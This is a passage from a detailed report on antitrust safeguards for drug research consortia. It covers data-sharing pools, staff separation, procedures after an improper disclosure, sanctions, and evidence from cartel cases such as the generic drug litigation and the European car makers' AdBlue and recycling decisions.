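These cases show that exchanges with many contributors can go wrong, but they provide less evidence on whether the rule was too lenient when companies followed all of it. The DOJ has since settled with Agri Stats, a data firm that allegedly gave meat processors "loosely anonymized" reports. The American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), from a US think tank, notes that the firm probably operated outside the old safety zone. It recommends that the agencies set new limits on contributors and market shares, since companies now have none.

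A consortium can still use the old figures as a minimum when it surveys costs or wages, provided its lawyers don't describe them as a safe harbour. They are a poor guide to sharing research data. A three-month delay may be long enough for the price of a scan, but a rival could use a five-year development plan for most of those five years. Results from the placebo group of a trial that ended a decade ago may have no competitive value. The intermediary should ask which decision the data could influence, and wait to share the data until the company has made and announced that decision.

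### Pools of past trial data

TransCelerate and the Critical Path Institute both run data pools that let users work with individual patients' records. Averages would often be useless to these users, because a statistician designing a trial needs to know how patients of a certain age and disease severity fared. The pools therefore protect competition mainly by limiting which data go in.

TransCelerate's *Historical Trial Data Sharing* describes a pool of records from control arms, the groups of patients who received a placebo or an existing treatment instead of the new drug. Member companies remove patients' identities and share the records through an online platform, where other members can search and download data for defined uses. The platform's clinical sections hold records from more than 95,000 patients, and TransCelerate applies separate legal, privacy and governance rules to each section.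 It does not appear to have published these rules.

Control-arm data show how a disease progresses without the new drug, but not whether the drug works. They can still contain commercially useful information, such as which patients a company enrolled and what it measured. Most of this information is less sensitive once the trial is over, particularly if the company has published it. Removing patients' names protects their privacy but does not hide the company's plans, so a consortium should not count it as an antitrust safeguard.

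PharmTech's *Pharma Companies Form a Clinical Information-Sharing Consortium* (2010) reported that the Critical Path Institute had released an open Alzheimer's database covering 11 company trials and 4,000 patients. The companies also agreed to record data in a common format. *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Consortium* (Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute's staff now clean and combine patient-level data from sponsors, model how the disease progresses, and build tools for simulating trials. A company that needs only the simulator does not have to see a rival's records.

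Researchers who do receive records get them with some details missing. *APOE-ε4 allele[s]-associated adverse events reported from placebo arm in clinical trials* used data from thousands of the pool's placebo patients, but the data did not include the names of the drugs or trials. A rival might identify some trials by comparing the records with published papers, but it would mostly learn what those papers had already disclosed.

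Users can also limit how they exploit the data by completing their analysis plan before they receive it. *Assessment of clinical and neuroimaging efficacy of treatment targeting tau pathology* compared patients on an experimental Alzheimer's drug with matched placebo patients from the pool. Its researchers completed their plan on 19 November 2024 and received the data a week later. They did this for scientific reasons, to keep themselves from choosing whichever comparison made the drug look best. A dated plan would also help to show why a company needed the data.

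The institute's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium handles more sensitive data, because rivals could learn from a toxicology file what drug a company is developing and what is going wrong with it. The institute has not made public how it divides access to those files. For a project on kidney markers, a company could usually submit results under a code number, omit the drug's chemical structure, and favor compounds it had already publicly abandoned. If the structure matters scientifically, the institute's staff could examine it and report only whether it affects the test.

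### Keeping staff apart

A consortium can separate staff at the intermediary or inside each member company. The contract project separated them at the intermediary. The withdrawn health care statements similarly recommended that hospitals buying supplies together use a negotiator who worked for none of them and kept each hospital's communications confidential from the others. A consortium's data manager should follow the same practice. If the manager tells company B that company A's file is late because its trial has stalled, redacting the file does not keep that information from company B.

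A member company separates its staff by letting only a few named employees, none of whom works on a competing drug, open the shared data. They may give colleagues an answer, such as "180 patients should be enough", but not the records behind it. The company logs who opened which file and keeps those employees off competing projects until the data have lost their value. Outsiders can seldom check whether a company follows these rules, so the consortium relies on each company to enforce them. A company with only one Alzheimer's statistician can't separate its staff this way and would need the intermediary to run the analysis.

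Separation would also defeat the purpose of some pools. TransCelerate lists better internal trial design among the benefits of its control-arm data, but strict separation would exclude the people who design a company's trials. The data in such a pool has to be safe for them to read, so deciding what data to include matters more than restricting who can read it.

### The cancelled study

In a 2016 interview, TransCelerate's chief executive, Dalvir Gill, said that sharing about 30 databases had already helped to cancel one large study and halve the number of patients in another (Brennan, 2016, *TransCelerate Progress on Trial Efficiencies Unimpeded by Pharma Regulators*). Gill could not name the cancelled study because the information was proprietary.

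The smaller study is easier to judge. A company that planned to give 300 patients a new drug and 300 a placebo might use old records in place of the second group. If regulators accept the comparison, the company could still test the drug, at lower cost and with fewer patients taking a placebo.

It is unclear from Gill's account whether cancelling the study was a saving or a loss. If the company wanted to learn how patients fare on existing treatment, and the pool already held the answer, repeating the work would have wasted money and exposed patients to an unnecessary trial. But if the study would have tested a new drug against a rival's, patients may have lost a possible treatment, and the rival may have faced less competition.

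It was more likely a saving if the databases were the placebo and standard-of-care records that TransCelerate was then pooling. The company could not have learned from those records that a rival's drug was ahead, but it could have learned that patients on placebo improve so much that any benefit from a drug would be hard to detect in a trial. Several companies might read the same records and, each for a sensible reason, stop developing drugs for the same disease. The number of independent attempts at a treatment would then fall without any agreement between the companies.

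As with the proposal at the liver meeting to delay new trials, the legal risk is greatest if members decide together. A company that studies the pooled data and cancels its own trial has acted alone, although a claimant could still challenge the data exchange that informed its decision. The company should therefore record, when it decides, which question it used the data to answer, who made the decision and what it will do with the money instead. It should not share that record with other members.

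## What to do when a member breaks the rules

A breach procedure cannot make delegates forget a company's plans once another delegate has revealed them, but it can stop further disclosure and keep the listeners from using the information in their decisions. It also gives the listeners' companies evidence, which they may need years later, that they did not want the information.

Published rules mostly cover the first few minutes after a breach, but a research consortium also has to deal with what the delegates heard. Innovative Medicines Canada stops discussion of a topic that is prohibited, or that a participant is unsure about, until lawyers have advised on it. At the ABPI, any concerned attendee can ask the chair to suspend and postpone a discussion. The *Antitrust Guidelines* (2024) of CLOC, an association for people who run company legal departments, require members to object, and to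 leave if the discussion continues. Members who leave must insist that the minutes record their departure, and must inform CLOC's lawyer.

### The steps

1. Object aloud. "Please stop, I can't discuss your company's plans" is enough. Nobody should ask a follow-up question, even to check whether the speaker was serious.
2. Stop the discussion. The chair or counsel closes the subject without repeating the remark.
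3. Leave if it continues, and say why. In an online meeting, delegates should explain before they disconnect, or the others may think the connection failed.
4. Have the minutes record the objection and any departure, with times. If nobody is taking minutes, the delegate writes a note the same day.
5. Phone counsel that day. An email asking colleagues what to do would spread the information.
6. Quarantine any document that contains the information, including the delegate's own notes.
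7. Decide whether the people who heard or read it may go on working on competing products.
8. Consider reporting the exchange to the authorities.

A delegate can object, leave and phone a lawyer without legal training. Each company's own counsel should make the decisions after that, because consortium counsel usually doesn't represent the companies and shouldn't learn their research plans.

The delegate's note has to be accurate. Venable's *Lesson from Smith* (2013), a law firm's advice on improper conversations, recommends a memo stating that the employee left immediately and neither received nor provided any information. A delegate who heard the remark can't truthfully say they received no information. The note should give counsel the substance of the remark, how long the discussion lasted and what the delegate did about it.

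### Why silence may not protect a company

A company whose delegate says nothing after an unwelcome remark has less evidence to rebut a claim that it joined an agreement, though the delegate does not break section 1 of the Sherman Act just by hearing the remark. CLOC warns that people who "silently acquiesce in illegal activity" can face criminal liability, with fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. This overstates the danger of a stray remark, since prosecutors would still have to prove that the listener joined an agreement.

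A company that did join a conspiracy can limit its liability by withdrawing. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), prosecutors accused plasterboard makers of fixing prices, partly by phoning one another to check what they were offering particular customers. The trial judge told the jury that a company could withdraw only by notifying every other conspirator or by going to law enforcement. The Supreme Court found this too narrow. It allowed juries to consider any affirmative acts inconsistent with the conspiracy's aim, if the company communicated them in a way reasonably calculated to reach the others. A clear statement at a meeting, followed by a letter to any participants who were absent, could meet that test.

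Doing nothing does not count as withdrawing from a conspiracy. Calvin Smith, convicted over his part in a drug-dealing ring, had spent the last six years of the conspiracy in prison. He argued that prosecutors should have to prove he had not withdrawn. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden on him and held that "passive nonparticipation" was not enough. It reasoned that a defendant knows what he did to leave, while his fellow conspirators will probably refuse to testify. By the same logic, a drug company could not leave an unlawful agreement simply by sending nobody to the next meeting. The law firm Venable advises companies to make their exit "unambiguous and memorable".

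A company that can prove it withdrew from a conspiracy is still guilty of having joined, but it is not liable for what the others do afterwards. Withdrawal also starts the limitation period for prosecuting the company.

European law is harder on a company that listens in silence, because courts may presume that it used what it heard. To rebut the presumption, the company must publicly distance itself from the exchange or report it to the authorities, according to the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD. "Publicly" means in front of the other participants. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the test is how those participants understood the company's intentions. If a delegate frowns and changes the subject to show that she objects, but the others think she is just moving on, her company probably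 hasn't distanced itself.

Companies have another defence if the information arrives in writing. *Eturas* (2016) concerned a message sent to travel agencies through a shared booking system. The Court of Justice said a recipient could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that it never received the message, did not look at the relevant section, or looked only after some time had passed. A delegate who receives a rival's file by mistake should therefore not open it.

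Sometimes nobody notices a disclosure during the meeting. The Commission therefore recommends circulating accurate minutes soon after each meeting, so that companies can spot the problem and object.

### Keeping the information out of decisions

Quarantining a document means keeping it but stopping anyone from using it. Recipients should not forward it. They should not delete it either, because an investigator may need to see what it contained and who read it. Consortium staff can remove the file from the shared site, ask each company which of its people opened it, and leave one copy with counsel. They should also check for automatic meeting summaries, which may contain the same information.

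A company can choose who sees the data in a planned exchange, but after an accidental disclosure it has to keep any delegate who learned too much out of the decisions that the information could affect. A toxicologist with no say in her company's trials can usually keep working as before. The head of a rival programme who has heard a competitor's trial date should stay out of decisions about her own trial's timing until the date is public or no longer matters. Counsel should tell her colleagues only that she can't take part, because the reason would reveal what she heard.

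A small company may have nobody else who can run the programme. It could save a copy of the existing plan, dated before the meeting, and have someone who did not hear the remark approve any changes. This is a weaker safeguard than removing the person who heard it, because she would still give advice. But suspending the programme to avoid suspicion might harm competition more than the remark did.

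### Reporting to the authorities

Most slips in a scientific meeting do not call for a leniency application, because leniency is for members of cartels. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* describes a policy under which the first company or individual to report its own part in a cartel avoids prosecution if it cooperates and meets other conditions. This gives each cartel member a reason to report before the others do.

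Since April 2022, a company seeking leniency must also report promptly. The DOJ measures promptness from when the company's board or lawyers learn of the conduct, so the period may begin with a delegate's call to counsel. Foley & Lardner's *Antitrust Division Announces Update to Its Leniency Program and Revamps Answers* (2022) notes that the DOJ encourages applicants to seek a marker, which holds their place in the queue while they investigate. The law firm also stresses how much cooperation the DOJ expects, including support for related civil litigation. A successful applicant that gives civil claimants satisfactory help can limit what it owes them to actual rather than triple damages.

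Applying for leniency would make sense for a company whose delegate had agreed with a rival to divide diseases between them. It makes little sense for a company whose delegate overheard an enrolment figure, because applicants must admit to a criminal antitrust violation. In Europe, the Commission may treat an information exchange as a cartel if the companies aimed to coordinate their competitive behaviour, and it can exempt the first company to report a secret cartel from fines. Reporting there also helps a company that only received information to rebut the presumption that it used what it heard.

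If a company's lawyers spend months deciding what to do about a serious breach, the delegate may report it to the DOJ first. Mondaq's *DOJ's Revised Antitrust Corporate Compliance Guidance* describes a US rewards programme, announced in July 2025, that pays individuals, but not companies, 15 to 30 per cent of any fine or penalty resulting from their information. On a $50 million fine, that would be $7.5 million to $15 million.

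### A programme that ends next quarter

In this invented case, five drug companies are testing whether a protein in the blood predicts heart failure. The project manager asks why company A has offered no samples for the summer. Its delegate replies, "We're dropping our heart failure drug next quarter." The company has not announced this.

The news would help some members more than others. B is testing a similar drug and may decide to stop too. In Krieger's study, companies were more likely to do so after a rival's failure. C has a different kind of heart failure drug in trials and may feel less need to hurry. D and E have no competing programme. The European Union would probably treat A's remark as commercially sensitive, as it does other plans to leave a market.

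| When | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | B's delegate | "Please stop. I can't discuss that, and I'd like the minutes to show that I objected." |
| Within a minute | Chair | Closes the subject and asks C, D and E to state their own positions; all three object |
| Rest of the meeting | Project manager | Plans the study without A's summer samples |
| Same day | Delegates | Phone their own companies' lawyers |
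| Next day | Minute-taker | Records the disclosure and the four objections, but not A's plan |
| Within a week | Each company's counsel | Decides whether to restrict the delegate's work |

The chair asks the other three because B's objection might not protect companies that stayed silent. B's delegate leads its competing programme, so B removes her from any decision about the programme's future until A's news is public. C's delegate runs a laboratory and has no say over trials, so he can continue his work, but he must not tell colleagues what he heard.

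A could reduce the harm by making its announcement earlier, which would give outsiders the same information. It might first need to tell the patients and doctors in its trial. If its board has not made a final decision, A should wait for one, because the Commission warns that publicly announcing mere intentions can signal a company's strategy to its rivals. If A is listed on a stock exchange, nobody who heard the remark should trade its shares before the announcement.

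On these facts, nobody needs to apply for leniency, because the remark was uninvited, the other companies objected, and there is no sign of an agreement. If C's delegate had offered to drop an asthma drug in return, lawyers for both companies should have considered applying for leniency that day.

Suppose B ends its own programme six months later. A claimant might blame A's remark, but B could produce its earlier plan, its own trial results and the names of the people who made the decision, none of whom had heard the news. If B's delegate had kept quiet and continued to run the programme, B might have ended it for the same good reasons but found them much harder to prove.

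### Sanctions

Member A's delegate was careless but stopped when asked, so a written reminder would probably be enough. Consortia can impose stronger sanctions for worse conduct, at least if their membership agreements provide for them.

| Sanction | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder, copied to the company's lawyer | A careless remark | Easy to ignore |
| Removal of the delegate | Repeated slips, or refusal to stop | The project loses an expert, and the replacement may know more secrets |
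| Suspension of the company | The company encouraged the disclosure or won't help counsel | The project may lose data and samples |
| Expulsion | The company deliberately used the consortium to collude | The consortium loses funding and may face a lawsuit |

A consortium that depends on its members' money may hesitate to do more than remind a member of the rules. Expelling a large company could end a project that patients and other members need. If company representatives control the board, they may also treat a colleague leniently because their own delegate could be the next to face discipline.

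Consortia also have legal reasons to be cautious, because a rival that competitors jointly exclude may claim that they organised a boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supplies retailer without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat this as automatically illegal without evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A consortium that holds the only large set of patient records for a disease might have that kind of control. The Association for Molecular Pathology requires its disciplinary procedures to be uniform, and CLOC warns associations against "unreasonably severe penalties" for breaches of their codes.

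A consortium that ignores a violation also takes a risk. Under European law, a body that passes on competitors' sensitive information can be liable even if it sells nothing in the market. The Commission considers whether the body intended to contribute to the companies' anti-competitive aims and either knew what they were doing or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A consortium whose staff kept distributing members' trial dates after counsel had warned them would have a weak defence.

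Members should agree on sanctions before anyone has broken the rules, when no company knows whether it will be the accused or a judge. The membership agreement could let board members from universities and patient groups decide cases on counsel's advice, after hearing from the company. It should also set lighter penalties for delegates who promptly report their own slips, since harsh penalties for honest mistakes would encourage people to hide them.

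### The public record of breaches

No public enforcement decision, court judgment, consortium report or lawyer's account appears to describe an improper exchange inside a drug research consortium. There is therefore no public evidence of how these consortia handle breaches or whether any has suspended or expelled a company for one. Authorities have brought cases over contacts between generic drug makers and between car makers, but neither group was a drug research consortium.

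Breaches may be rare, since many delegates are scientists with no say over prices and lawyers review some of their agendas. But with so many meetings, at least some breaches are likely. If the IQ Consortium's 90 or so working groups each met monthly, they would hold about 1,080 meetings a year, and a breach in one of every thousand meetings would mean about one a year in that consortium alone.

Counsel may also correct breaches quietly. Under Innovative Medicines Canada's rules, for example, reports of possible breaches go to its own lawyers. Careful minutes leave out any secret a member disclosed, and legal advice about the disclosure may be privileged. Outsiders therefore could not distinguish a consortium that handled every breach well from one that had none.

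Violations are also hard to detect. An insurer that overpays for a drug can compare prices and sue, but patients can't notice that a drug was never developed. If two companies abandon similar programmes within a few months of each other, there will often be an innocent scientific explanation.

Low enforcement interest could explain the lack of government cases, since one remark with no obvious effect would rarely justify an investigation. It would not by itself explain the absence of private lawsuits, though claimants would struggle to prove what a delayed or abandoned drug had cost them.

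Quiet correction and poor detection are together the most plausible explanation for the low number of reported breaches, because neither requires thousands of delegates to be unusually careful. Consortia could test this by publishing the number of objections, referrals to counsel and sanctions each year, without naming companies. They could also survey delegates anonymously. If delegates remembered improper remarks that counsel had never heard about, the number of reported breaches would be low because people stayed silent in meetings.

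## Evidence on which safeguards constrain behaviour

A safeguard constrains behaviour if it stops members from sharing or agreeing to something they otherwise would have. This is hard to show because nobody can observe the same meeting without the safeguard. If a consortium reads out an antitrust reminder every month and has never had a breach, the reminder may have worked, or the members might have complied without it.

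Some safeguards prevent an improper exchange, some reveal one so that somebody can act, and some only document what happened. Demonstrating each of these effects requires different evidence.

| Effect | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing | Counsel deletes an enrolment date from a slide | The draft slide, counsel's edit, and no sign that rivals learned the date another way |
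| Revealing | A delegate reports a rival's offer to delay a trial | A dated report from someone who was there, and the action that followed |
| Documenting | Minutes give the scientific reason for a decision | Minutes that agree with emails, notes and witnesses |

Drug research consortia offer little public evidence of any of these effects. The clearest example of prevention is the 2008 contract project, in which the companies never received one another's contracts. There are no public breach cases, so the best evidence on failure comes from other groups of competitors that met regularly.

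### Generic drug makers at industry events

Nearly all US states and territories have joined lawsuits against almost 50 generic drug manufacturers. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Court Approval for Nationwide Settlements* (2026), the states allege that executives negotiated illegal agreements at industry dinners, trade shows and customer conferences, and stayed in touch by phone, email and text message.

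The claims have reached different stages:

- The states allege that companies fixed prices, rigged bids and divided markets for hundreds of drugs, with some coordinated price increases of more than 1,000 per cent. No trial has tested these allegations.
- In separate criminal cases, seven companies, including Sandoz, Teva and Apotex, admitted fixing the prices of particular drugs. They did so between 2019 and 2023 in deferred prosecution agreements, under which the DOJ drops the charges if a company meets its terms. The admissions cover far fewer drugs than the states' claims.
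- By October 2026 the states had settlements worth $496.5 million with Sandoz, Glenmark, Lannett, Bausch, Apotex and Heritage. Most of the money comes from Sandoz, whose $400 million settlement won a judge's preliminary approval that month, as Law360's *States Win 1st OK Of $400M Sandoz Generic Price-Fixing Deal* reported. A settlement ends a claim without a court deciding whether it was true.
- A federal judge in Connecticut has narrowed some of the remaining claims. Law360's *Ex-Actavis Exec Escapes Some Drug Price-Fixing Claims* describes a ruling that the evidence could not prove a former executive had joined several alleged conspiracies over single drugs. But the same court ordered G&W Laboratories, an alleged ringleader, to face most of the claims against it, according to Law360's *'Core' Generics Leader Must Face Most AG Price-Fix Claims*.

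The states expect a trial in 2027. A Pennsylvania judge paused related proceedings in September 2026 after one defendant alleged that a court-appointed official had a conflict of interest (Law360, *Mylan's Conflict Concerns Halt Antitrust Bellwether Trial Plans*).

If the allegations are true, better lists of prohibited topics would not have helped. Every standard list bars price fixing, and executives who negotiate over dinner already know they should not. Agendas and the other formal parts of a meeting protocol would not have applied to dinners or text messages. The states also say the companies used phrases such as "fair share" and "playing fair" for their arrangements, so a lawyer who searched their emails for talk of prices might have missed much of the discussion.

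A company had a better chance of catching this conduct than an association did. It could have limited which executives with power over prices went to these events, recorded their contacts with rivals, and compared phone records with later price changes. But the events may not have mattered much, because the executives had one another's phone numbers and could have colluded without them.

Research consortia differ importantly in that most of their delegates cannot set prices. The case mainly shows the risks of conduct around meetings and of sending commercial staff to them.

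### German car makers' technical meetings

The meetings in the European Commission's 2021 case against German car makers were closer to those of a research consortium, because the participants were discussing engineering. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Car makers can remove most of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car inject more liquid or go further between refills.

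Portolano's *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, a law firm's summary of the decision, describes regular meetings of a "circle of five" made up of BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche. On 25 June 2009 the companies agreed to use small AdBlue tanks of 8 to 10 litres, enough for about 10,000 kilometres. In 2011 they agreed to make the tanks even smaller. They knew that using more AdBlue would clean the exhaust better than the law required, and the agreement removed the pressure to compete on cleaner exhaust.

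The Commission fined the companies €875 million in total. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object, which needs no proof of harm, so arguing that they had never carried it out did not help the companies.

The companies told the Commission that they had organised the meetings to avoid competition problems, and that the discussions were not relevant to competition. The Commission disagreed, partly because car makers advertise their environmental performance. The companies' internal documents also showed that they thought customers cared about refills. It is unclear what precautions the companies took, so the case cannot show whether a particular one failed.

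In a letter to the companies (*Case AT.40178*, 2021), the European Commission's competition department listed eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The table compares some of them with the unlawful conduct.

| Joint work | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tank sizes and distance between refills | Unlawful | Limited competition on how well cars cleaned their exhaust |
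| Shape of the filler neck | No further investigation | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent effect on cleaning |
| Software platform for dosing AdBlue | No further investigation | Each company set the doses for its own models |
| Quality requirements for parts | No further investigation | These were minimums, and any company could demand more |
| Planning the supply of AdBlue | No further investigation | Acceptable if companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
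| Common position on future emissions laws | No further investigation | Acceptable if limited to influencing legislation |

A list of banned topics about prices and customers would not have covered the AdBlue tank agreement. A lawyer reviewing the agenda might have missed it too, since "AdBlue tank" and "AdBlue filler neck" look equally technical. A more useful check would have been to ask, for each item, whether the decision would stop a company from making a better product than its rivals.

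Consortia can ask whether an agreement leaves each member free to do more than the law requires. If several drug companies agree on how to measure kidney damage, each can still test its own drugs more carefully than regulators require. But if they agree not to run more safety tests than the legal minimum, they have done what the car makers did, even though both agreements would appear in the minutes as standards for kidney testing.

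The risk was harder for the companies' lawyers to see in 2009. This was the first cartel case that the Commission based only on limiting technical development, so it cut the fines by 20 per cent.

The case came to light because Daimler applied for immunity in 2015, after the unlawful conduct had ended. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the agreement, but leniency did not protect anyone who had bought a car in the preceding five years.

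### A cartel that appeared in the minutes

A second European car case provides better evidence on minutes and compliance training. On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car makers and their trade association, ACEA, a total of about €458 million over the recycling of old vehicles. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed £77.7 million in fines the same day.

The CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* reports that ten manufacturers and two trade bodies admitted breaking competition law. The manufacturers had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required, and most took part in this agreement from 2002 to 2017. Several had also agreed not to pay the firms that dismantled old cars.

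The companies and ACEA were known for strong antitrust procedures. According to an account of the case on the law firm blog Competition & EU law insights, they trained staff in competition law and had "solid compliance processes in place". The account suggests that lawful joint lobbying on a recycling directive gradually spread into commercial subjects without anybody noticing.

The participants knew they had an agreement on advertising, even if they did not realise it was illegal. The CMA found that it was set out in a document, sometimes called a "gentleman's agreement", whose purpose was to "avoid a competitive race". Manufacturers challenged others that broke it, and ACEA chaired meetings and intervened when companies departed from the terms.

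Emails, internal documents and meeting minutes all mentioned the agreement. The minutes gave investigators evidence but did not constrain the members, who continued the agreement for 15 years. An outside antitrust lawyer reading a year's minutes might well have spotted the problem. A consortium can get some of this benefit cheaply by having such a lawyer read a sample of its minutes each year and ask what the members are no longer free to do.

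Having ACEA, the carmakers' association, chair the meetings was no safeguard either. A chair from an association may not be neutral, because members fund the association and it may see its job as keeping them in agreement. The Commission fined ACEA only €500,000, a small deterrent compared with Volkswagen's €127.7 million fine.

Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, reported this cartel and escaped a fine, as it had in the emissions case. When the Commission opened its investigation in March 2022, only about six months of the limitation period remained.

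### Smog-control research in the United States

The oldest of these cases concerned a joint research programme itself. American car makers agreed in 1953 to cooperate on reducing exhaust pollution, and their trade association ran the work through committees. In 1955 they agreed to share patents without royalties. When the DOJ sued in January 1969, Time's *Autos* reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work together.

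The DOJ alleged that General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association had used the programme to hold back pollution controls. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment and in buying patents from others. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment.

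The companies denied the charge. In October 1969 they settled without a trial or any admission, through a consent decree, which is a court order that both sides accept. General Motors' lawyer later told a court that the purpose of settling had been to end the government's suit and get on with the technical work. Chrysler's lawyer called the private claims that followed "utterly without merit". No court ever decided whether the companies had conspired.

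The alleged contact took place in formal, well-documented meetings. An appendix to the *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) lists reports that 12 panels and committees made to a parent committee in January 1968. The attached papers include General Motors' account of a charcoal canister for trapping fuel vapour and Ford's history of its own work on evaporation. Later that year, companies presented summaries of their 1969 emission systems to one of the panels. These titles would be unremarkable on any research consortium's agenda. They do not show whether the exchanges sped up the technology or reassured each company that its rivals were no further ahead.

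No public record appears to show that the committees had antitrust guidelines of the modern kind. The 1969 decree supplied some. Its text, reprinted in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), banned agreements to exchange "restricted information", meaning confidential material on applied research and on the development, manufacture or sale of pollution controls. The companies could still share:

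- basic research into the causes and effects of emissions;
- information mainly about equipment and methods for testing the devices;
- information needed to test advanced prototypes, if they exchanged it only for that purpose;
- anything already published, including papers given to scientific societies whose members did not all work for car makers.

The decree also barred agreements to delay installing devices, to restrict publicity about research, or to assess outside inventors' patents jointly. The companies had to leave the patent-sharing agreement within 120 days. For ten years they could not file most kinds of joint statement with regulators without permission, and they could never agree to withhold their individual views. That last rule addressed the risk, which consortia seldom mention, that every company will tell a regulator a safety measure is impossible and nobody will contradict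 them.

If there was a conspiracy, two safeguards might have exposed it earlier. Before hearing its rivals' plans, each company could have recorded its own decision on when to install a device. Independent engineers with access to the results could have said publicly which devices were ready. Government encouragement provided neither safeguard and did not protect the companies from the suit.

It is hard to tell whether the decree changed the companies' conduct, because the strict emissions limits Congress passed in the Clean Air Act of 1970 would have pushed them to develop controls anyway.

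In 1982 the court, at the request of both sides, dropped the decree's ban on exchanging restricted information and allowed otherwise lawful joint research. It kept the ban on agreeing to delay installation. It also allowed some other agreements, including those to restrict publicity, if the companies sent the DOJ a copy. The revised order therefore relied less on stopping engineers from talking and more on keeping their companies' decisions separate and visible to the government.

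### Research on associations and joint ventures

Case studies show how safeguards fail but not how often. Economists have studied larger samples, but mostly to find where collusion occurs and seldom to test particular rules.

Hay and Kelley's *An Empirical Survey of Price Fixing Conspiracies* (1974) examined more than 60 criminal cases that the DOJ won or settled between 1963 and 1972. Trade associations appeared most often in conspiracies with many members, which are hard to organise without a regular meeting. Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviewed this and similar work and reported that associations were involved in a quarter to a half of the cartels in US samples.

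These figures do not show that associations cause cartels, because the samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught and almost every industry has an association. To estimate the added risk, researchers would need comparable industries without associations.

Two studies of research joint ventures bear more directly on consortia. *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Goeree and Helland, 2010) examines the effect of the DOJ's 1993 leniency policy reform, which made collusion riskier without changing the scientific value of joint research. If companies joined ventures only for the science, the reform should not have affected their decisions to join. In data on ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, the probability of joining one fell after the reform by an average of 34 per cent among telecommunications companies, 33 per cent among computer and semiconductor makers,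 and 27 per cent among oil refiners.

The result suggests that some companies valued the ventures partly as a cover for collusion. Other things changed around the same time, but Congress's extension of legal protection to joint production in 1993 cannot easily explain the fall, because it should have encouraged companies to join. The three industries also did not include pharmaceuticals.

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) used filings under the National Cooperative Research Act and looked for falling market shares among participants in research ventures, because companies that collude to raise prices tend to lose sales to outsiders. It found signs of collusion where direct competitors belonged to several ventures together. Ventures between companies that did not compete appeared to make those companies more efficient.

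The largest drug companies often belong to the same groups, including TransCelerate, the IQ Consortium and several disease projects, so a lawyer who reviews one consortium's agenda sees only part of what its members tell one another. Each company should therefore keep its own list of the groups in which its staff meet each rival.

Both studies are evidence that the risk is real, but neither compared ventures with and without antitrust safeguards, so they do not show which rules reduce it.

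### Do compliance programmes reduce violations?

A compliance programme is a company's system of policies, training, checks and discipline. Researchers struggle to measure its effect because they see only the violations that come to light. A good programme may also uncover more violations and so make a company look worse. Many companies adopt a programme after an investigation, so programmes are associated with past offences even if the programmes prevent future ones.

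Parker and Nielsen (2009) surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer law. *Corporate Compliance Systems* reported that formal systems made some difference to how well companies managed compliance, but that managers' commitment, oversight and the resources they provided mattered at least as much. The companies described their own practices, so the survey is better evidence of good compliance management than of fewer violations.

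Evidence from outside antitrust is less encouraging. In *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, McKendall and colleagues (2002) compared large US companies' ethics programmes with their workplace-safety violations and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. Researchers have better data on safety violations than on cartels because inspectors visit workplaces and record what they find, but safety violations may have different causes from price agreements.

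The evidence suggests that a written programme does little by itself but may help when managers support it. The recycling cartel is consistent with this, since training and procedures were in place while the companies' own representatives enforced the agreement. No published study appears to have tested agendas, reminders, counsel's attendance or minutes separately.

### What the Justice Department looks for

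US prosecutors also try to assess whether a compliance programme works in practice. In November 2024 the DOJ updated its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations*, which guides prosecutors in deciding whether to charge a company and what sentence to recommend. Its three opening questions are whether the programme addressed criminal antitrust violations, whether it detected the violation and helped the company report it promptly, and how far senior managers were involved.

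Much of the rest asks for proof that the rules operate. For a company that sends scientists to research consortia, the most relevant points are these:

| What prosecutors consider | What a drug company could show |
|---|---|
| Whether it tracks contacts with competitors, including at association meetings | A current list of delegates, the groups they attend and the rivals they meet |
| Whether training fits the employee's work and whether the company tests it | Examples about targets and trial dates, with delegates' answers |
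| Whether compliance staff have enough authority, independence and resources | A case in which they removed a delegate or withdrew from a project |
| Whether it preserves messages, including those that delete themselves | A rule on messaging apps, and checks that delegates follow it |
| Whether employees can report concerns confidentially and without retaliation | Records of reports, and agreements that do not stop employees from going to the authorities |
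| Whether it monitors, audits and revises the programme | A finding from an audit and the change that followed |

The 2024 version covers new technology, such as software that sets prices, in more detail than the 2019 version, and it states that the same considerations can matter in civil investigations. It applies to companies, so a consortium cannot satisfy it on its members' behalf. The consortium could still help them by giving each company an accurate attendance record and telling the company's lawyer whenever counsel interrupts one of its delegates.

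The criteria reflect prosecutors' experience, not experiments. They are still a better guide than a policy's length or wording, because almost every item requires evidence that a company could not produce if its programme existed only on paper.

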